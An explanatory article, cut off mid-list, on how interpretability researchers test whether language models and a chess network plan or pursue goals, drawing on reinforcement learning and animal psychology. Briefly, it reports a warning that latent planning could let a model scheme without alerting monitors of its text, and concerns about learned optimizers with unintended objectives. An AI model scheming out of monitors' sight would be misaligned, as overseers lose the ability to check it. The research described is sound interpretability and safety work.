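# When an internal mechanism in a neural network counts as planning or as a goal

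## What the question is, and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the weights and from the intermediate values that the network computes. Researchers in the field have reported that some language models and some game-playing networks plan, meaning that they choose their present step by using an internal representation of a future outcome. What has to be true of an internal mechanism for the words "planning" and "goal" to describe it correctly? The question is partly experimental and partly about definitions.

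A rhyming couplet shows the difficulty. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added a line about hunger that ends in "rabbit". Perhaps it wrote that line one word at a time with no ending fixed, and at the last position the need for a rhyme and the talk of carrots together made "rabbit" the likeliest word. That would be improvisation. Or perhaps "rabbit" was already in place before the line began, and the model composed the earlier words so that they would lead there. Both histories produce the same couplet, so rereading it settles nothing. (Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, and instead found candidate rhyme words active at the line break.)

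Asking the model is no more reliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. But they had found that one pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

The question also matters for safety. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call planning that a model never writes out "latent planning". They warn that it could let a model scheme (work towards a secret goal) without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

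### How a language model produces a line of text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

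Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks the information at one position. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in. If h₀ is the starting vector and Aₖ and Mₖ are what attention and the MLP contribute in layer k, then the vector after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ).

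Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. An activation is the value the network computes at a particular place, such as the residual stream at layer 20 over the word "Tower".

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass, and each pass yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. On each pass, the model has only its fixed weights and the text so far to work with.

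Attention gives a model built this way a place to keep a plan. In a language model, attention reads only from the current position and earlier ones, so the activations at a line break cannot depend on the words that follow. They are the same on every later pass and remain available to every later position. If the activations at the line break represent "rabbit", they can influence each word of the next line, and they cannot be a result of that line, which the model has not yet written.

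### A network that plays chess

A policy network takes a situation and gives a probability for each available action. The most studied example is the one inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, an external procedure that explores many continuations before it picks a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network gives a probability for every legal move on a board after a single forward pass, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

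The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens, so researchers can study what the network represents on a given square. Attention runs in both directions between squares. The network doesn't produce its output word by word, so any consideration of future moves has to happen within the 15 layers of one pass.

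In chess, the alternative to planning is a stored heuristic, a learned rule that goes straight from features of the current position to a move. For example, attacking two pieces at once with a knight is often good, and a network could learn to recognize that pattern and play the move without computing what happens next. A strong move therefore doesn't show whether the network planned, just as the rhyme doesn't.

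### Tools that read a network's state

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's tools into those that observe a network's internal state and those that change it. Observing the state can show what the network represents, but researchers have to change the state to show what the network uses.

The simplest observational tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as a word's part of speech or a chess move two turns away. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when the researchers had distributed it as random noise, so that the network's task could not have depended on it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead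 behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) could read the opponent's coming replies from Leela's activations, but interventions gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected the choice of move.

The logit lens reads a network's internal state without a trained classifier. It takes the model's final step, which converts internal states into token scores, applies it to an earlier layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, applying the lens to layer 20 at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Later layers can still overwrite what the lens finds, and the model may rely on information that doesn't appear among the high-ranking tokens.

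Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that respond to one recognisable concept. One way to find them is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input h, computes a list of feature strengths z = f(Wh + b), and rebuilds the MLP's output as Vz + c, where W, b, V and c are learned and f is a simple non-linear function. Training also pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any input. Researchers then name a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

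When a "rabbit" feature is active, the model's state at that point matches a pattern that elsewhere goes with rabbits. The name is an interpretation, and the transcoder only approximates the MLP, with varying accuracy. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with features from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to every later layer. The substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The researchers made this test deliberately hard by keeping only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Barez and colleagues add that the reported results come mainly from small models and short texts, and advise checking the match for each new model and task.

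An attribution graph links features to explain one particular output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error terms for what the transcoder failed to capture. Each edge has a weight for how much one node directly raises or lowers another. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "Austin". It also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", which contributes to the same answer and looks like a learned association between the two cities.

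A graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced its output. It describes the substitute model with errors patched over, and the original may reach the same token in a different way. Researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed when they build the graph, so it shows which information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their published cases are selected successes.

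### Tools that change a network's state

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If a behaviour then breaks, the network needed that component for it, but the result does not show which information in the component mattered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations encode the sentence's language, the fact that it concerns a location, and the landmark's identity, and ablation may destroy all three. An ablation that changes little is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes take over the missing component's function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

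Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves its activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally yields "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried the information the model uses to distinguish the two landmarks. In chess, Jenner and colleagues patch activations between a puzzle and a copy with one small change that alters the best move.

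Patching an activation from the intact prompt into a run on the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B send it the right signal. A search for sufficient components misses both, because restoring one leaves the other wrong. A search for necessary components finds both, because damaging either one breaks the output. If A or B alone is enough, the first search finds both and the second misses them. In either direction, patching traces only the difference between the chosen prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it does not support claims about behaviour outside the set tested.

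Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h while the network runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the direction. In the couplet, a researcher can suppress "rabbit" at the line break and check whether the next line ends differently. A planning site is a position and layer where changing the activation changes a word that comes much later.

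Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction, or uses it as strongly. In one experiment Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", and the answer changed only once the new features reached about four times their activation in an ordinary prompt about synonyms. Steering also does not work equally well in every case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces part of the variation to the examples from which researchers derive the direction, and finds that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point the same way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern across several model families, in which steering works better when activations for the presence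 and the absence of a behaviour lie further apart. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the representation, because the researcher may have had a poor direction.

### Whether a mechanism plans, and whether the model does

Suppose that, in the couplet, a "rabbit" feature is active at the line break, the graph links it to the line's last word and to words before it, and suppressing it changes the whole line. Together, these results are good evidence that, on this prompt, part of the network represents a future word and influences the words leading up to it. Whether the model plans also depends on how often the mechanism operates, across what range of tasks, and whether it controls the output when other mechanisms favor a different one.

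Interventions on a handful of prompts cannot establish all that. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their transcoder had missed the features. The Dallas graph raises a different problem, since an intermediate step and a shortcut can both contribute to the same answer.

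The answers to the two questions can also differ in the opposite way. A model that writes out a list of steps and then follows it is planning in its text, even if no single forward pass contains a representation of the final outcome.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests the gap directly in chess. It repeats the experiments Jenner and colleagues used to detect look-ahead on puzzles that Leela's network "forgets", to learn whether the look-ahead mechanism fails on these boards or runs normally and something else overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. On such a board, the network contains a mechanism that represents good future moves, but it plays a move that the mechanism did not choose.

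## What separates planning from stored habits and learned associations

When learned priors override look-ahead on a chess puzzle, the network contains two ways of choosing a move that lead to different moves. Psychologists have studied a similar conflict in rats for decades. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, defines both ways of choosing exactly.

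### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s,a). The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total reward a learner should expect after taking it, including rewards that come much later:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′).

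The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A learner with the right values only needs to pick the action whose value is highest.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares two ways of getting these values. A model-based learner stores P and R, which describe single steps, and works out the formula when it has to choose. It follows each action to the states it may lead to, then follows the actions available there, and so on. Daw and colleagues call this tree search because the possible futures branch. A model-free learner stores one number for each action or state, a "cached" value, and looks it up without storing P or R.

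The model-free learner gets its numbers by trial and error. In the version that Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) give in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, V(s) is the value of state s, and a step from s to s′ produces a prediction error:

δ = R(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The learner then changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α sets the speed of learning. This method, called temporal-difference learning, raises V(s) if the step turned out better than V(s) predicted.

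A cached value predicts total future reward without representing the outcome that provides it. A value of 8 could stand for food, water or a warm corner. A model-free learner relies on these values, so it has something closer to a stored heuristic, whereas a model-based learner plans because it represents the food itself and the steps that lead to it.

### The successor representation

A learner can also store something between these two. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed representing each state by the states that tend to follow it. *Reward Bases*, a later paper on learning about several kinds of reward, derives the idea in a few lines. Let r be the list of rewards in all the states, and let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, given how the learner currently behaves. The value of a state is the reward there,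 plus the discounted reward one step later, plus the discounted reward two steps later, and so on:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. M is the successor representation, and its entry M(s,s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting in s, with later visits discounted. To evaluate s, the learner multiplies each M(s,s′) by the reward at s′ and adds up the results. It doesn't have to trace any path, because M already combines all of them.

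Dayan showed that a learner can acquire M with the same temporal-difference method that a model-free learner uses for values. Unlike those values, M keeps places separate from rewards. However, it combines the layout of the world with the learner's own behaviour, since T depends on both.

### Three learners in one maze

Suppose a maze has one junction. The left passage leads to room A, whose door opens on food worth 10 with probability 0.8 and on an empty box otherwise. The right passage leads to room B, whose door always opens on water worth 6. All three learners are trained with γ = 1 until their estimates are correct. Left is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and right is worth 6, so all three go left.

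Suppose the food spoils, and each learner finds out somewhere else that it is worth 0 before returning to the junction. The model-based learner recomputes the value of going left as 0.8 × 0 = 0 and goes right. The learner with the successor representation still expects 0.8 visits to the food after going left, multiplies that by the new reward of 0, and goes right too. The model-free learner still has a value of 8 stored for going left, so it goes left.

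The model-free learner has to walk the path before its preference changes. If α is 0.5, the stored value of room A falls from 8 to 4 on the first walk to the spoiled food, but the value of going left stays at 8 because room A still had its old value when the learner entered it. On the second walk, the value of going left falls to 6, which ties with going right, and on the third it falls to 4.

The second test restores the food's value to 10, retrains the learners, and then swaps the doors so that room A leads to the water and room B to the food. Each learner is placed directly in each of the two rooms, sees where the doors now lead, and is then returned to the junction. The model-based learner puts the new steps into the formula, gets 6 for left and 8 for right, and goes right. The learner with the successor representation goes left. Its expectations for the two rooms are up to date, but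 its expectations for the junction still come from the old layout. The model-free learner also goes left.

| Learner | What it stores | After training | Food spoiled | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Single steps and rewards | Left (8 against 6) | Right (0 against 6) | Right (6 against 8) |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and rewards | Left (8 against 6) | Right (0 against 6) | Left (8 against 6) |
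| Model-free | Action values | Left (8 against 6) | Left (8 against 6) | Left (8 against 6) |

Before the changes, the learners all make the same choices. Spoiling the food makes the model-free learner choose differently from the others, but only swapping the doors makes the model-based learner choose differently from the one with the successor representation.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues applied this logic to people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). In their first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three images that ended in different rewards. The researchers then swapped either the final rewards or the links between the middle and last images, and showed participants the changed sequences only from the middle image onwards. When asked which starting image they preferred, participants revised their preferences after both changes,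 but more after the change in rewards. A purely model-based learner would revise equally after both, and a learner that relied only on the successor representation wouldn't respond to the new links. A mixture of the two fitted the results best.

Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people are model-based but learn links more slowly than rewards. A large new reward appeared at a place participants could reach but had learned not to visit. Only the rewards changed, so a model-based learner that is slow with links should adapt easily, while a successor representation would still predict the old route. Participants adapted about as poorly as they did to new links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) still considers slow link learning as an alternative account of such data, and simulates a model-based learner with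 a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

### Outcome devaluation, and the belief and desire criteria

The spoiled-food test comes from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike held that animals tend to repeat rewarded actions, so a rat presses a lever because earlier rewards strengthened the link between the situation and the press. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns that pressing produces food. His account predicts that the rat will press less when it stops wanting the food, and will stop pressing when pressing no longer produces it (Drummond and Niv, 2024).

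Outcome devaluation tests the prediction about wanting. In the usual procedure, as Daw and colleagues describe it, researchers train hungry rats to press a lever and then enter the compartment where a food pellet arrives. Next they lower the value of the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally they give the rats the lever again but deliver no pellets, because delivering them could teach a rat from experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a cached value would fall.

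Moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, as the model-based learner does, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. Practice therefore seems to shift control from computed values to stored ones, but not always. Rats that choose between two actions with two different rewards stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Entering the food compartment, the action closest to the reward, also seems to stay sensitive, although Daw and colleagues call the evidence less persuasive.

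Damage to different brain regions disrupts the two kinds of control separately. Rats whose dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, is damaged or has lost its dopamine supply stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive even after moderate training. Each system can evidently control the behaviour when the other fails.

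Daw and colleagues propose that the brain chooses between tree search and stored values by using whichever is less uncertain about an action's value. Tree search can work well with little experience, because one new fact immediately affects every value that depends on it, but each step of search adds error. Stored values take more experience to become accurate, but looking one up adds no error. The model therefore predicts that animals will rely on tree search early in training and on stored values later, except in complicated tasks and for actions close to the reward. It also predicts that brain activity in each system will reflect the action with the highest value in that system, even when the other system controls the animal's behavior.

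Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson drew criteria for a goal-directed action from these experiments in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). The action must depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome (the desire criterion) and on its knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the belief criterion). Dickinson combined the two in a 2016 definition, quoted in the lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. Under this definition, an action is goal-directed if a representation of the causal link between action and outcome interacts with a representation of the outcome's current value, in a way that makes the action a sensible means to the goal.

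Devaluation alone doesn't establish the belief criterion. A rat may press a lever less because the sight of it reminds the rat of food that made it ill, even if the rat doesn't know that pressing produces the food. *Actions and Habits* (2018) therefore requires that the effect of devaluation depend on the causal link between the action and the outcome. One test is to give the rat a lever and a chain that produce different foods, then devalue only one food. If the rat knows what each action produces, it should reduce only the action that produces the devalued food, whereas a general dislike of the box would reduce both.

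A failed devaluation test is also ambiguous. Some actions become sensitive to devaluation only after the animal has tried the food since it was devalued. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may have a habit, or it may not yet know that the food has become unpleasant. In a 1995 reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson accepted that nobody can test a claim about an animal's beliefs in isolation, because someone can always rescue the claim by revising a background assumption. They defended the criteria as useful in practice but did not claim they were logically decisive.

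Researchers can test a language model in a way similar to feeding an animal until it is full, by replacing the model's representation of a future word with another. If the words leading up to that point change to suit the new word, they depended on the outcome the model represented. The intervention changes the internal state directly, so the researchers don't need to assume that the model has learned about the change.

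### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The philosopher Ned Block argued against inferring mental processes from behaviour in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine built to hold a one-hour conversation by typing. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into the hour. Each time the human types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The machine converses as well as an intelligent person, but it only retrieves lines that others worked out in advance. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

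The argument applies to planning. Someone could write a table for the maze with an entry for every history a learner might have, including "the food has spoiled, so go right" and "the doors have changed, so go right". The table would pass both tests, and any other test covered by its entries, without representing food or computing a value. The successor representation is a less extreme case. It passes the devaluation test without tracing a path, so a researcher who ran only that test would mistake it for a model-based learner.

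One objection is that such a machine could never exist, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. Block replied that his argument needs the machine to be possible only in principle, since it is about what intelligence is. In experiments, though, the size does matter. A table with one entry for each history of 30 yes-or-no observations has more than a billion entries, and chess has vastly more positions than Leela's network has weights. A network that plays well on positions it has never seen must generalize, which rules out a complete table. This doesn't show that the network plans, since a compact set of heuristics can generalize too. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out which compact procedure it uses.

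### The search criterion

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. They were concerned that training might produce a model that runs such a search using a different objective from the one its developers intended.

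Whether a system meets this standard depends on its internal structure. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designers did the optimizing. Similarly, training can select a network for winning at chess even if nothing inside the network compares moves by how likely they are to win.

The model-based learner in the maze meets the standard because it computes a value for each of its two options from represented outcomes and takes the better one. A language model that represents "rabbit" at a line break and writes towards it may not meet the standard, because it may never have compared "rabbit" with anything, but it would still be planning. A chess network could similarly look ahead without search, by following one line of play for several moves without weighing it against others.

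The criterion is hard to apply because almost every network scores options in some sense. Scoring counts as search only if the scores measure how well each option serves an objective that the network represents. A language model scores every possible next token, but the score usually measures how likely the token is to come next, and the network can compute it without representing any outcome the token would bring about. If scoring tokens were enough, every language model would be an optimizer, and the term would not distinguish one from another. To apply the criterion, researchers therefore have to find three things inside the network: the options, the objective, and the process that evaluates the options by the objective.

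### Definitions for language models

The definitions researchers use for language models are weaker than the search criterion and easier to test. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions on a model that has read n tokens and internally represents a token or concept t. In forward planning, this representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce a context that licenses t, meaning words after which t fits.

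Some definitions of planning require causation because a researcher may be able to read a future token from a model that has no plan. For example, a probe could recover tokens far ahead in a model that always outputs the same token, or in one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, because their outputs are perfectly predictable. Neither task needs planning.

Requiring backward planning excludes learned associations. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the condition for forward planning, but the representation is a fact the model retrieved early and used late. The model doesn't need it to write "is", which would follow whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is", however, the next word should be "an" because the word after it will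 be "accountant". To choose "an" for that reason, the model has to use a representation of "accountant" before writing the article.

A model could produce "an" before "accountant" without planning if it stores "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word, and has begun to retrieve it. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sentences like "there is 1 dog left", in which the number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as one word, and they report that models plan in these cases too.

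Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that works much like a transcoder but reconstructs its own input activations. A feature f in layer l has a direction W in the model's activation space, and they test the feature against two definitions.

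A model is planning for a word at a given position if some feature there passes two tests, future-token encoding and precursor influence. A feature passes the first if it points towards a word that comes later. To check this, the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's vector W and see whether the later word is among the K highest-scoring tokens. A feature passes the second if it affects the tokens leading up to that word. To check this, the researchers replace the activation h at an earlier position with h − αW and let the model continue from there. The next token and at least one token between it and the target word must change, and the target must disappear from the output.

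If a feature that fails the planning test encodes the future word but affects the output only when the model is about to produce that word, Nainani and colleagues count it as improvisation. If it encodes no future word, they label it "neither", although it may be needed for grammar or formatting. They use "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to the earlier occurrence, and when an intervention turns the output into nonsense, because the target's absence may be a side effect of damage.

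A feature can have precursor influence without backward planning. Suppose that suppressing a "rabbit" feature sends the line to a different subject, so that the next word and the middle words change and "rabbit" never appears. The feature then has precursor influence, but the result shows only that the line depended on it. To show that the original words were suited to "rabbit" in particular, a researcher would need to substitute a different target and check whether the new words lead to it.

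A test for future-token encoding can also miss a plan. A model might plan to end a story with a reconciliation without favouring any one word. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions allow for such a planned concept, but a test based on the highest-scoring tokens of a single feature may not detect it. Nainani and colleagues state that their definitions aren't exhaustive and list their assumptions, including that a feature that raises a word's score is about that word.

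Both definitions are weaker than the search criterion because they don't require the model to compare options. They also don't correspond to the desire criterion, because they don't require the target to have any value for the model. Backward planning comes closest to the belief criterion, because the earlier steps have to depend on what leads to the target. This dependence doesn't settle whether the target is also a goal.

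### Tests that separate planning from its rivals

When a researcher finds that a network's state contains information about something the network will do later, there are four possible explanations. The network may be planning, or it may be following a stored heuristic that happens to lead to that outcome. It may have learned an association between something in the input and the later output, or the information may be present but unused. These explanations predict different results in five tests.

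| | Swap the target | Look at the steps before it | Move the intervention in time | Block the usual route | Look for rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The target changes, and so do the steps before it | They suit the target and change with it | An early change redirects the whole sequence; a late one comes after the steps are fixed | New steps lead to the same target, or the target changes to one within reach | Needed for search; may be missing if the network follows a single line |
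| Stored heuristic | There is no target state to swap | They follow from the present situation | A change affects each step only when that step is due | The rule reacts to the new situation, with no pull towards the old target | Several actions may have scores, but no computed outcomes lie behind them |
| Learned association | The later output changes; the steps before it don't | They would be the same for another target | An early change can work, but only on the associated output | The output still appears if its cue remains | Several associated outputs may be active without any comparison |
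| Present but unused information | Nothing changes | They may match the target without depending on it | No change has any effect | Behaviour doesn't follow the information | A probe may find them, but removing them changes no choice |

Swapping the target is the most direct test, because it corresponds to devaluing the rat's food. It separates planning from association only if the researcher also checks whether the steps before the target change. If a researcher replaces the early representation of "Austin" with "Denver" and the model ends the sentence with "Denver", an association explains the result as well as a plan does. When replacing "accountant" with "baker" also changes the earlier "an" to "a", an association between the input and the final word isn't enough to explain the result.

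Evidence of planning has to come from cases where a different target would change the steps before it. A line of verse that could end equally well in "rabbit" or "habit" is weak evidence of which word the model was planning to use when it wrote the line. In the couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Nainani and colleagues describe it, suppressing "rabbit" changed the ending to "a powerful habit". Researchers therefore have to examine the middle of the line as well as the ending.

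Suppressing the feature for a word at different points in a line separates planning from improvisation. If the model is improvising, suppressing the feature just before the word is due should change the word, and suppressing it at the beginning of the line should change nothing. If the early intervention changes the word and also alters the words in between, the model had committed to the word early. An early effect alone doesn't show planning, though, because a retrieved association like "Austin" can also be present from the start.

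Researchers can adapt the detour experiment to neural networks by blocking the usual route to a target. In Tolman's original, as Russek and colleagues describe it, an animal learns the shortest path to food, then finds that path blocked and has to choose a new one. With a language model, a researcher can force an unexpected word into the middle of a line and see whether the model still steers towards its target. A model that gives up the target may still have had a plan, since a good planner drops a target it can no longer reach. The test works best when another route is available and a heuristic would be unlikely to find it.

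Researchers can also block a feature's indirect routes to the output. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened an "accountant" feature, which raises the score of "an", while holding all the model's other features at their normal values, so that it could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker. This suggests that the feature works partly through others, including features for saying "a" or "an", and doesn't raise the score only because its direction happens to be similar to that of "an".

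Rejected alternatives matter mainly for deciding whether a model searches among options. Evidence of search would be a score for each candidate, where changing one candidate's score changes which one the model selects. Finding two candidate rhymes in the model's activations isn't enough, because the sound of "grab it" could activate both by association.

The last row of the table is the hardest to establish, because a poorly targeted intervention also changes nothing in a network that does plan.

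### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone could accept all these tests and still object that there is no real boundary between planning and habit. Training can store the results of planning. A rat seems to begin by working out what a lever does and ends up pressing it regardless of the outcome. A network trained to copy a chess engine's moves stores in its weights conclusions that the engine reached by search. Many cases are also intermediate. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems commonly search partway along a path and use cached values for the rest, and the successor representation stores one part of the calculation and computes another. On this view, every system falls somewhere on a scale from fully stored to fully computed.

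Russek and colleagues give the strongest reply, writing that the difference the algorithms predict on tests like the spoiled food and the swapped doors is "categorical, and not a question of degree or learning speed". A model-based learner that has learned the relevant fact locally can choose correctly on its first trial at the junction. A model-free learner generally can't, however long its earlier training was, because it has to travel from the junction to the changed place before the stored value at the junction can change. In the maze, the model-free learner needs three such walks, while the model-based learner needs none.

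The objector can answer with Dyna, an algorithm that Russek and colleagues also discuss. Dyna stores cached values, but between real steps it replays remembered or simulated steps and updates the values from them. With enough replay, it can match a model-based learner. A Dyna learner that rests after it finds the spoiled food may therefore go right on its next visit without computing outcomes at the junction. But it did compute what would follow from going left, using a stored record of the maze, before it returned. The distinction can therefore be made more exact by specifying when the outcome was computed, which a researcher can test even in a hybrid like Dyna. The learner should go left if tested immediately, before any replay, and right if tested after enough replay.

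A language model's weights don't change while it writes a line, so any response to a change that the experimenter makes at that moment has to be computed in the activations. But the weights may already contain a rule that covers the change. If training included many mazes in which food was sometimes spoiled, a network could learn "if the food is spoiled, go right" and pass a test with spoiled food on its first try without planning.

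Varied tests can make a stored rule of this kind less plausible, although they can't exclude it. Suppose that the food and the water can each be worth any whole number from 1 to 10. A table needs an entry for each of the 100 combinations, while a learner that computes values needs only the two numbers and the probability. With ten outcomes instead of two, there are ten billion combinations. A network that answers correctly on combinations that weren't in its training data can't be relying on a table, but it could still be using a shortcut, such as "Go to whichever prize is larger, and to the water if they are equal." This shortcut ignores the probability, but it is wrong in only 5 of the 100 combinations, when the food is worth 6 or more and the water is worth exactly one less. A researcher who drew combinations at random would find that the shortcut gave the best answer 95% of the time,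 so the combinations worth testing are those where the shortcut and the calculation disagree.

The objection is right that the distinction is a matter of degree for whole systems. A single network can mix both kinds of mechanism, and networks vary in how much of their behaviour comes from computed outcomes, how far ahead they compute, and on how many kinds of problem. But for a particular quantity on a given choice, the network either derived the outcome from a representation of the steps leading to it or retrieved a conclusion already learned in training. In the successor representation, the expected visits are stored and the value is computed, and the two maze tests distinguish the stored quantity from the computed one.

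## Reading future outputs from a network's activations

Most research on planning in language models before 2025 relied on decoding. Researchers took the activations at one point in a text, built a decoder that predicted what the model would write later, and checked the prediction against the model's actual output. Some treated accurate predictions as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that accurate predictions show only that the activations contain the information.

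### Decoding the next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and they wanted to know whether the activation over "in" also contains information about "York".

Pal and colleagues compared several methods for reading later tokens from an activation in GPT-J. The simplest were linear maps from the activation to a later token. Another method transplanted the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue from there. The most successful method transplanted the activation to the end of a learned prompt, a string of ten artificial token vectors trained to make GPT-J produce the original continuation.

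The learned prompt recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. A baseline that used counts of which token usually follows which reached 20.1% for the token after next. The learned prompt worked best on activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer. The information about later tokens therefore isn't just a by-product of the final prediction.

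Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Accuracy on the token after next was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. The learned-prompt method also feeds in the tokens in between, so the model has already received "New" when it has to produce "York". Linear maps, which use only the activation, mostly scored between 20% and 30% at the layer where the learned prompt did best. Pal and colleagues don't call any of this planning.

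### Decoding paragraphs and whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, do make that claim. They trained small probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal a story would introduce
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
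- whether that choice would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

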